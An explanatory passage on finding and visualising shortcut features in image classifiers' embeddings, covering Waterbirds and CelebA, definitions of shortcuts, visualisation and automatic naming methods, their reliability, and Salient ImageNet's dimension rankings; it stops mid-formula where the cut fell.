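# Finding and visualising shortcut dimensions in the embeddings of image networks

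## Embeddings, their dimensions, and what counts as a shortcut

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". All of its layers except the last condense the picture's pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the embedding. The last layer computes the class from the embedding.

Such networks can reach high accuracy without relying on the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list examples from earlier work. In ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, most butterflies appear with flowers, and most tench, a freshwater fish, appear in an angler's hands. Networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that were visible in the images and differed between hospitals.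 Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut feature or a spurious feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat the two terms as near synonyms, though "spurious" more often refers to a badly assembled dataset and "shortcut" to a pattern that networks pick up easily.

The embedding is a natural place to look for shortcuts, because everything the last layer can use has to pass through it.

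### From picture to class score

ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network and the usual test case in this field, produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit in the network's penultimate layer. Papers call each position in the embedding a dimension, a neuron or a neural feature. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), a method for correcting trained classifiers, divides the network into a feature extractor, which maps the picture to the embedding, and a linear classifier, which maps the embedding to one score per class.

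The linear classifier holds one weight for every combination of dimension and class. A dimension's activation multiplied by its weight for a class is its class contribution, and the score is the sum of the contributions:

score = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_M w_M

Here v₁ to v_M are the activations for one picture, and w₁ to w_M are the weights for one class. Real networks usually add a constant for each class, which does not depend on the picture.

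Suppose an embedding has only three dimensions, with activations (2, 1, 0.5), and the weights for "waterbird" are (1.0, 1.5, −0.4). Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 2.0, 1.5 and −0.2, which add up to a score of 3.3. The network computes a score for "landbird" from the same embedding with other weights and predicts the class with the higher score. The first dimension contributes most although the second has a larger weight, so the weight alone does not determine how much a dimension matters for a given picture. If the second dimension responds to water, a researcher can set its activation to zero, which lowers the "waterbird" score to 1.8, and see whether the prediction changes.

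Because the score is a sum, evidence from the background can outweigh evidence from the object without erasing it. In a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the class score of a complete picture roughly equalled the score of the same bird on plain grey plus the score of the same background without the bird. Dimensions that mix bird and background could produce the same sums, so this result does not show that the two occupy separate dimensions.

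### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most experiments use datasets in which the shortcut is known in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the most common one, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

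The same researchers made a second test from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network has to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and the accompanying attribute is gender.

A class and a shortcut attribute together define a group, which gives each dataset four groups. Zheng and colleagues list their sizes:

| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
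| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond | female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond | male | 1,387 | 180 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, or 95%. It would get every image in the two small groups wrong. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, it would get half the images right.

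In CelebA, the link between gender and hair colour is looser. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, but only 24% of the women are blond, so the rule "woman means blond" would be right for only 55% of the images. Being male is a better predictor of not being blond, since only 2% of the men are blond, so the shortcut mainly lowers accuracy on blond men.

Average accuracy hides such failures, because the groups that expose them are small. Researchers instead compute the accuracy for each group separately and report the lowest figure, the worst-group accuracy. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. (Their Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set, which is why it can stay so high on a balanced test set.)

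For ResNet-50 with standard training on Waterbirds, Zheng and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% and Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9%, while the original study reported 60.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues' own figure fell to 24.1% when they only strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A method's improvement therefore means little unless the baseline comes from the same set-up. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a single picture changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In Waterbirds, three landbird species are wrongly labelled "waterbird", according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

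Both datasets are also very simplistic, according to *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023). Each has two classes, two groups per class, and a simple shortcut that networks learn very early in training. A method that finds the shortcut in these datasets may still miss one that emerges late or involves many groups.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

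In Waterbirds, feathers and bill shape are the intended object features, also called core features, because they are part of what makes a bird a waterbird. The water behind the bird accompanies the class in the training data without being part of it, and it is a shortcut feature if the network uses it. Noise is anything unrelated to the class, such as random variation in brightness.

Zheng and colleagues reproduce the distinction in a small artificial dataset. Each example has three numbers: a noisy copy of the label, a noisy copy of an attribute that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and pure noise. A simple classifier trained on these examples draws its boundary between the two large groups, those in which the attribute and label agree. It then performs poorly on test data in which they mostly disagree.

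For real photographs, researchers define shortcuts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it co-occurs with a class but is not essential to defining it. Someone has to judge what is essential, and that judgment does not depend on whether any network uses the attribute. Hermann and colleagues measure how strongly a network's decisions follow a feature, compare this with how strongly a statistically optimal classifier's decisions would, and count only the excess as shortcut bias. The same patch of water can therefore be a shortcut for one network and harmless for another. Kirichenko and colleagues call a feature spurious if it correlates with the class in the training data but does not predict it in the minority groups.

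The three criteria agree on a network that mistakes a duck in a forest for a landbird, but they disagree in other cases. Real waterbirds do live near water, so the background can be legitimate evidence, and whether it fails as a cue depends on which pictures the network is given next. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network so that it relied less on backgrounds, its accuracy fell slightly on ordinary photographs, where the background does help to predict the class.

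What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task, since nothing in the pixels marks water as the shortcut and the bird as the object. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the Waterbirds pictures but changed the task to naming the background, which made the bird the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with the usual 95% correlation between bird and background, and 36.1% when the training set contained no exceptions.

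Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, propose a formal definition to replace these informal usages. They distinguish three existing approaches, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the distribution changes, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition covers tasks with two classes and features with two values, such as "water" and "land". Two pictures have the same value for a core feature exactly when they belong to the same class. For a noise feature, whether two pictures have the same value is uncorrelated with whether they belong to the same class.

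Defining a shortcut requires comparing two features, such as the background of an image (α) and the kind of bird it shows (β).

1. Collect all pairs of pictures that differ in background but show the same kind of bird. For each pair, write 1 if the network puts both pictures in the same class and 0 if it does not. Subtract 1 if their true classes agree and 0 if they differ. The average over all pairs is S(α).
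2. Do the same for all pairs with the same background but different kinds of bird. The average is S(β).
3. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S(α) is smaller than S(β). The shortcut bias is (S(β) − S(α))/2.

A network that uses only the background separates every pair in step 1, although the true classes are the same, so S(α) = −1. It groups every pair together in step 2, although the true classes differ, so S(β) = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. For a network that uses only the bird, S(α), S(β) and the bias are all 0.

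The comparison makes explicit that a feature is a shortcut for a particular network and in place of a particular other feature, which the informal definitions leave vague. Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to any other feature. They also prove that if a core feature exists and the network's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100%, some shortcut relative to the core feature must exist. A few errors of any origin therefore guarantee a "shortcut", which may be one that no person would recognise as a pattern, so the size of the bias is more informative than its existence. The definition also does not apply directly to embeddings, because an activation takes a continuous range of values and someone would first have to choose a threshold that splits it in two.

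### Three meanings of "non-predictive"

Researchers who want to remove shortcuts often look for non-predictive dimensions. The word can describe quite different conditions.

A dimension may be irrelevant in the training data, in which case it is statistical noise and its activation is as high for landbirds as for waterbirds.

A dimension may be misleading once the correlation breaks. One that responds to water is an excellent guide to the class in the Waterbirds training set and a useless one in the balanced test set. This is the sense that matters for shortcuts, and here a non-predictive dimension means one whose high values do not indicate the right class once the training correlation is gone, even if they did before. (Some shortcuts are harmful in a stronger sense: the pattern alone, with no object present, is enough to produce the class.)

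Finally, a dimension may encode a property of the picture that the last layer hardly uses, because the dimension's weights in that layer are too small to change any score much.

Ordinary feature selection can remove irrelevant variables but still keep misleading ones, because it selects the variables that best predict the label in the data at hand, and shortcuts predict it well. Zheng and colleagues make this point about L1 regularisation, a penalty that drives the weights of less useful variables to zero. It does not distinguish features of the object from shortcuts, and it may favour shortcuts because they are often easier to learn.

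The problem comes more from the data than from the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues applied the same penalty when they refitted the last layer on about 500 Waterbirds images, with equal numbers from every group so that the background no longer predicted the class. This time the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. But someone must identify and label the shortcut before they can build a balanced sample, and a search through the embedding is meant to avoid that work.

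Most of the evidence for information that is present but has little effect comes from decoding, in which researchers freeze the network and train a new linear classifier to read some property from its activations. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images that varied in shape, colour and texture, with only one of the three relevant to the task. They could still decode the irrelevant properties above chance, though less accurately than before training.

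In a related case, networks trained on Waterbirds encode and use the bird, but the background outweighs it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on the standard data and another on data in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. Worst-group accuracy on normal test pictures was 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, both networks reached about 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey.

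Successful decoding does not prove that training on the task created the information. In a further test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked two images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a 7 or 9 below. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to tell the bottom digits apart. It reached 92.5% accuracy, apparently because general sensitivity to pen strokes was enough. With photographs of cars and trucks in the lower half, the same procedure reached only 61.4%.

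### Why networks learn shortcuts

Networks often use an imperfect shortcut even when the object is more reliable evidence of the label. Hermann and colleagues explain this by separating two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In their artificial data, it is the probability that the sign of the feature matches the class. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and it includes anything that makes the network use the feature more than its predictivity would justify.

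The experiments varied predictivity and amplification independently. The object feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the shortcut was equally or less predictive but more strongly amplified in the input. When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it, and additional depth strengthened it.

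In their theoretical analysis of a simplified two-layer network, the feature that prevails is the one with the larger product of amplification and distance between its average values in the two classes. This distance grows with predictivity. A shortcut with half the object feature's distance therefore prevails once its amplification is more than twice as large. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the direction of the trade-off between amplification and predictivity is more trustworthy than its exact rate.

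Size is one source of availability in pictures. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable clue. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. On pictures where the two indicated different classes, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy.

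An easy feature can also keep a harder one out of the embedding. Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network, not an image model, lists of zeros and ones that contained two clues. A single linear layer could extract the easy clue, while the hard one depended on a nonlinear combination of inputs. The network relied more on the easy clue even when that clue was right 80% of the time and the hard one was right 90% of the time. The researchers could decode the hard clue reliably only when the network was using it.

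This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds results, where the bird could still be read from the embedding despite a very strong shortcut. Prior training explains much of the difference. Waterbirds networks normally start from weights learned on ImageNet, which contains many thousands of animal photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the last layer on balanced data raised it only to 53.9%. An ImageNet network whose earlier layers had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.7% with only a new last layer. On CelebA, which has a far larger training set, refitting gave 85.0% even from random weights. A dimension that responds to birds in a Waterbirds network may therefore well come from ImageNet training, so it is weak evidence of what the network would have learned from 4,795 pictures with a strong shortcut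 alone.

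## How a dimension is visualised

Researchers infer what a dimension responds to from the pictures that make its activation high or low, because dimensions don't come with labels such as "water" or "bill". *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) combined three kinds of picture: the photographs that activate a dimension most, heatmaps of those photographs, and altered copies that activate it even more. In *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), crowd workers used the same kinds of picture to judge whether a dimension responded to the object or to a shortcut.

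### The most activating images

The simplest method needs only the network and a collection of photographs. A researcher runs every photograph through the network and looks at the few that activate one dimension most. Singla and Feizi used the top five among the photographs that the network assigned to a given class. They looked at one class at a time because the network can use a dimension for several classes, and it may be a shortcut for only some of them. In their network, dimension 925 was a shortcut for both black swans and red-breasted mergansers, a kind of duck.

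The method shows real photographs, so it adds no artefacts. But photographs that share one feature usually share others. In an example from Singla and colleagues, the top images all contain sky, water and ground, so a viewer can't tell from them which of the three raised the activation.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows where in a photograph the response comes from. It takes little extra work in networks such as ResNet-50, which compute the embedding by averaging. Just before the embedding, the network holds a small grid of values for every dimension, usually 7 × 7, and each cell corresponds to a region of the photograph. The activation of dimension j is the average over its grid F_j:

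v_j = (1 / HW) Σ F_j(p, q)

H and W are the height and width of the grid, and the sum runs over all cells (p, q). Singla and Feizi turn the grid into a neural activation map by rescaling its values to run from 0 to 1:

NAM_j(p, q) = (F_j(p, q) − min F_j) / (max F_j − min F_j)

They then enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and overlay it in colour, with red for the highest values. For example, a 2 × 2 grid with the values 0, 1, 3 and 0 would give an activation of 1 and a map with the values 0, 0.33, 1 and 0.

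In the example with sky, water and ground, the red areas lay on the ground, which settled the question. Heatmaps have two weaknesses that follow from the formula. The formula rescales each photograph's heatmap separately, so the strongest cell always gets the value 1, and a faint response can look as red as a strong one. The maps are also coarse. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers a patch 32 pixels wide, so a red area can easily cover two overlapping things.

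### The feature attack

Singla and Feizi show such a case in a photograph of a cougar that also contains wires. The heatmap covers both, so the dimension could respond to the animal or to something that merely accompanies it. To decide, they used a feature attack, which changes the photograph itself so that the dimension's activation rises:

maximise v_j(x′) while ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and ρ limits how far the two may differ. At each step, the computer calculates which small change to every pixel would raise the activation fastest, makes these changes, and starts again from the result. Singla and Feizi took 25 steps. The attack amplified the wires, which are not part of a cougar.

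Singla and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs of monkeys, where the heatmap fell on the body in one, the tail in another and the face in a third. The attack strengthened limbs and tails against a green background, which suggested what the photographs had in common.

People mostly rely on the heatmaps. Singla and colleagues asked 312 crowd workers about 1,200 visualisations. Of the 5,971 answers, 43% rated the heatmap as the most useful view, 18% the feature attack, 32% both, and 7% neither. When Singla and Feizi's workers explained their judgments, they mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" ones 29 times. They had been told to consult the feature attack only if the heatmap was unclear, which partly explains the low count for "amplified".

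### Why adversarially robust models give readable pictures

The feature attack works poorly on ordinary networks. Singla and colleagues found that it raised the activation by making noisy changes too small for the human eye to see.

Tiny changes across a whole image can add up to a large change in a dimension's activation. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects the activation with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the direction that increases the activation then raises it by about 15, and nobody would notice the difference in the image. An attack changes the image in whatever way raises the activation fastest, so it produces these scattered changes before anything recognisable appears.

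Adversarial training makes this route much less effective. Ordinary training minimises the network's average error, or loss, on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance ρ:

minimise the average of [ max loss(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ ]

Here y is the correct class. Both studies used a ResNet-50 trained with ρ = 3. Training penalises such a network for any dimension that invisible changes can shift enough to alter the prediction. An attack has to make larger, coherent changes to raise the remaining dimensions substantially, and these changes tend to look like the pattern each dimension responds to.

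Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered photographs and less widely used, so researchers often visualise a robust network's dimensions to study an ordinary network. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that these dimensions describe attributes of the data and may not be part of the ordinary network's embedding. For example, if a robust network has a dimension for wires, an ordinary network may also use wires, but this has to be tested separately.

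### Activation values for correct and wrong predictions

Pictures show what a dimension responds to, and a plot of its activations shows how that response relates to the network's errors. To make the plot, the researcher splits the images of one class into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then draws the distribution of the activation for each set. NeuronTune, for instance, looks for dimensions that are more active on the misclassified images.

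Singla and colleagues made this comparison with a single threshold. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of the purses in ImageNet's training set. One dimension of the robust network responded to buckles, and on purse images where its activation was below 0.36, the ResNet-50's error rate was 42%. These images accounted for 64% of its errors on purses, which implies an error rate of about 21% above the threshold.

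They found a similar pattern for the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed. Of the images that the network assigned to this breed, 21% showed something else. That share was 32% among images where a dimension for dog collars was below its threshold, which implies about 16% among those where it was above.

The plot alone cannot distinguish parts of an object from shortcuts. The buckle and collar dimensions were both more active when the network was right, although a dog's collar, unlike a purse's buckle, is not part of the object. The plot also depends on the images used. If many of the photographs showed other breeds wearing collars, a collar dimension would be more active on the errors.

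### Images from a diffusion model

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) makes readable pictures for ordinary networks as well. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a realistic picture in a series of steps, guided by a text. The sampling method adds no further randomness, so the initial noise and the encoded text determine the picture. DiG-IN adjusts these inputs, instead of the pixels, until the picture strongly activates the chosen dimension. Because the generator was trained on real images, the result usually still looks like a photograph.

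A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training images that most activate the dimension, and Stable Diffusion generates eight images of each object. The object whose generated images activate the dimension most provides the initial text for the search.

In one ordinary ImageNet network, Augustin and colleagues found four dimensions that all responded to water. They tested two of these with pictures generated from the word "water", which activated them much less than the training photographs that activated them most. DiG-IN's pictures activated them more than those photographs did. Each dimension responded strongly to only one kind of water, so a label such as "water" can be correct without distinguishing one dimension from another.

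DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph and produce a neuron counterfactual, a version in which the activation of one dimension is higher or lower but the object stays nearly the same. The method first marks the area of the object, then maximises or minimises the activation with a penalty for changes inside that area. For a dimension that Singla and Feizi had labelled as a shortcut for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The network's confidence in the class changed greatly, although the crab itself hardly changed. A feature attack on the same dimension reached a higher activation, but it produced artificial patterns and mostly lowered the network's confidence in the class. The DiG-IN procedure also works for principal components.

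Augustin and colleagues measured how much of each heatmap lay outside the object in these pictures. The share was 77–86% for four dimensions that Singla and Feizi had labelled as shortcuts, and 31–50% for four labelled as object features. The comparison covers only eight dimensions, and the penalty favours changes to the background, which raises the share for both groups.

The method cannot reveal a pattern that Stable Diffusion cannot draw. It also shows only one pattern per dimension, so a dimension that responds to both sand and crabs could appear to respond only to sand.

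### Naming dimensions automatically

Inspecting an embedding of 2,048 dimensions by eye takes a long time, so several groups have automated the naming of dimensions. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the methods developed. Network Dissection compares the regions that activate a dimension with hand-drawn outlines of labelled concepts, and accepts a name if the overlap exceeds 4% of their combined area. CLIP-Dissect needs no outlines. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to find the concept whose scores best match the dimension's activations. Both methods can only choose names from a prepared list.

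Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions the images that most activate a dimension and has a language model condense the captions into candidate names. It then generates new pictures for each candidate and selects a name largely by how strongly these pictures activate the dimension. Generated pictures can help separate things that usually occur together in photographs, such as crabs and sand, but only if the image generator produces some crabs without sand.

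Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turned this into a loop. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the dimension strongly and five chosen at random, and then repeats three steps:

1. A language model receives the names tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
2. An image generator draws five pictures of it.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the dimension's average activation becomes the score.

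After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general name based on the three best so far, and LINE selects the one with the highest score overall. For one dimension, the initial names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop produced "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the selected names came from the language model and the rest from the ImageNet list. LINE needs only the activations, not the network's weights or gradients.

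Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on six combinations of network and training data, with 100 dimensions each. One of those methods, INVERT, combines labelled concepts with logical operators such as "and" and "or".

| Method | Average AUC | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

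The AUC is the probability that a picture generated from the name activates the dimension more than a control picture does, so chance level is 0.5. This test suits LINE because LINE also searches for names whose generated pictures strongly activate the dimension, and it used the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but was still the highest.

The correlation test compares a dimension's activation on each real photograph in a dataset with a model's estimate of how well the dimension's name fits that photograph. LINE scores highest, which Zaigrajew and colleagues take as evidence that its names match the full range of activations. However, its average correlation is below 0.05, which is weak support for that claim. Such correlations are kept low by the absence of specific concepts from most photographs, but the names evidently describe a dimension's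 strongest activations much better than its typical ones.

The ranking also depends on how the descriptions are judged. In Bai and colleagues' crowd study, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's description more than twice as often as the best competitor's, but it has the lowest AUC in the table. A software bug lowered its scores on two of the six networks, and Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to its use of cropped images.

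Another test compared LINE's pictures with those of DEXTER and DiffExplainer, two methods that use gradients to optimise the text given to an image generator. It used dimensions from Singla and Feizi's robust network, including five shortcuts for "bathing cap". LINE's pictures activated the dimensions more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's, which contained more visual artefacts. LINE did poorly on a dimension for graduation attire because none of its initial names led towards that concept.

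As a further check, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding dimension almost to zero. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or left artefacts, which made the result hard to interpret.

### Signals without a location and moderate activations

All of these techniques work best for things found in a particular part of the image. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which neither a heatmap nor a feature attack can display clearly. This matters for CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, because a heatmap that covers a face does not show whether the dimension responds to gender, age or expression.

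Most of the techniques also look for the highest activations. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) built an example in which this hides the shortcut. They trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

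The six test images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent tendency to be on the left. O'Mahony and colleagues then picked six random images with scores near zero. Three were other shapes on the left, which suggests that position alone had raised their scores. A large, clear square probably gets a high score wherever it is, so position would make a visible difference only when the evidence from the shape is weak.

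The experiment concerns class scores, which sum the contributions of many dimensions, and single dimensions may behave differently. But people also have trouble with the range of activations of a single dimension. When Singla and colleagues tested their tool with 14 machine-learning practitioners, four could not describe one of the two groups of images they inspected. Some dimensions combined several things, such as sky and wires. In other cases, the practitioners could not tell how the images' appearance related to the activation, and asked for more examples.

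### Whether the visualisations can be trusted

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tests pictures that a computer optimises from random noise to activate one unit of a network. It shows that someone with access to the network can fake these pictures by adding a small circuit that recognises whether the input is a natural photograph. For photographs, a unit behaved as before and responded to feathers, for example, but during visualisation it copied a different unit, so the picture showed a doughnut. Replacing all the visualisations in the last layer this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on such pictures alone.

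Geirhos and colleagues also examined a network that nobody had manipulated. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, so the activations for a visualisation of "cat" resembled those for photographs of cats no more than those for photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered class units in an ordinary network, so it does not directly apply to feature attacks on robust networks or to DiG-IN's pictures.

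Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing exactly which pictures give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, is not enough to predict the unit's response to other pictures. For any unit and any method of prediction, another possible unit has the same two extremes but differs so much elsewhere that the method does no better than always guessing the midpoint. The proof rules out a general guarantee, though prediction may work better in real networks. The result applies to every technique that shows only what activates a unit most, however realistic the picture. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real images.

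Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people find a shortcut they do not already suspect. The explanations they studied included heatmaps, but were of whole predictions rather than single dimensions. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs, adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. Of these, they kept only networks that clearly relied on the added signal, and compared them with networks that did not.

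When the researchers knew about the tag and included it in the test images, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On X-rays of hands, the similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag was 0.65–0.81, where 1 means identical. But the similarity was still 0.46–0.61 for networks that did not use the tag, so the heatmaps also produced false positives. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

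Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3, the midpoint of the scale, with any of the three types of explanation tested. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only one type lowered the median to 2. This type measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies, so the user has to suspect the right concept first.

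*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a follow-up, proposes a common measure for comparing different types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective after all. Inspecting an embedding dimension by dimension removes the need to guess the shortcut in advance, but someone still has to recognise it in the pictures, and a slightly blurred background is much easier to overlook than wires in front of a cougar.

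## Ranking dimensions by their contribution to a class

A network with 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 classes has about two million combinations of dimension and class, any of which could be a shortcut. People can't look at pictures for all of them, so a large search needs a rule for choosing which dimensions to inspect. In Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi introduced a rule that selects the dimensions that contribute most to a class's score, and they asked crowd workers what each one responded to. Later searches of ImageNet extended this procedure or tried to fix its weaknesses.

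### The importance score

Singla and Feizi calculated the score from the embedding of a robust ResNet-50. For each class i, the calculation has three steps:

1. Collect all training images that the network assigns to class i.
2. Average their embeddings, which gives an average activation r̄_j(i) for each dimension j.
3. Multiply each average by the dimension's weight for the class, w_ij.

importance of dimension j for class i = r̄_j(i) · w_ij

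A dimension's importance for a class is its average contribution to that class's score. The importances of all 2,048 dimensions add up to the class's average score, apart from the constant. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important dimensions for each class.

The score does not depend on whether the predictions are right. It is also computed separately for each class, so a dimension that added the same amount to every class's score could rank high for all of them without affecting any prediction.

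### Five votes per dimension

A crowd study of all 1,000 classes would have been expensive, so Singla and Feizi selected only unusually easy and unusually hard ones. They took the 50 classes with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest for each of two networks, grouping the images once by true class and once by predicted class. The four lists of 100 overlapped considerably, leaving 232 classes.

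For each dimension, five workers saw the five images that activated it most, together with heatmaps and feature attacks. They also saw the class name, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example photographs. Each worker said whether the dimension responded to the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. If at least three of the five chose "separate object" or "background", Singla and Feizi counted the dimension as a shortcut for that class, and otherwise as an object feature. The workers earned 10 cents per task and about $8 an hour, which implies roughly 45 seconds per judgment.

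The wording of the question changed workers' answers. Singla and Feizi first defined a shortcut as something that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs a shortcut, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked whether the pattern was part of the object, so limbs counted as an object feature.

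Of the 1,160 dimensions that the workers judged, 160 (14%) were shortcuts. At least one shortcut appeared in 93 of the 232 classes. For "drake", a male duck, the top five dimensions were three object features, such as the head, and two shortcuts, such as water. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were shortcuts.

### From five images to 65

A verdict based on five images may not hold for other images that activate the dimension. For each of the 160 shortcuts, Singla and Feizi therefore took the 65 training images of the class that activated the dimension most, about 5% of the class. From these 65, they showed workers the five with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. For 152 of the 160 dimensions (95%), most workers said yes.

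The 95% is a share of dimensions, not of images that contain the shortcut. Workers saw only the two ends of the range, and Singla and Feizi assumed the 55 images in between were similar. The test also checked only whether the pattern stayed the same, so it could not correct a wrong judgement about whether that pattern belonged to the object.

With this result, Singla and Feizi could use the heatmaps as masks that mark roughly where a shortcut or object feature appears in many images nobody had inspected. The first version of the dataset contained 52,521 images with these masks. Researchers use the masks to add noise to one region at a time and measure how much a network's accuracy falls.

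### Barlow and the shortcuts that cause no errors

Salient ImageNet's predecessor, Barlow, ranked dimensions by their connection with mistakes. Singla and colleagues used it to find the buckles on purses and the collars on Rhodesian ridgebacks. It relates a robust network's dimensions to the errors of any image network in five steps:

1. Collect all images of one class, or all images that the examined network assigns to that class.
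2. Mark each image as an error or a correct prediction.
3. Calculate the mutual information between each dimension and these marks, and keep the 20 dimensions with the highest values.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts errors from these dimensions, with at most three successive thresholds.
5. Report the branches that have a high error rate and contain a large share of all the errors.

Mutual information measures how much a dimension's activation reduces the uncertainty about whether the network is wrong:

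I(v_j; E) = H(E) − H(E | v_j)

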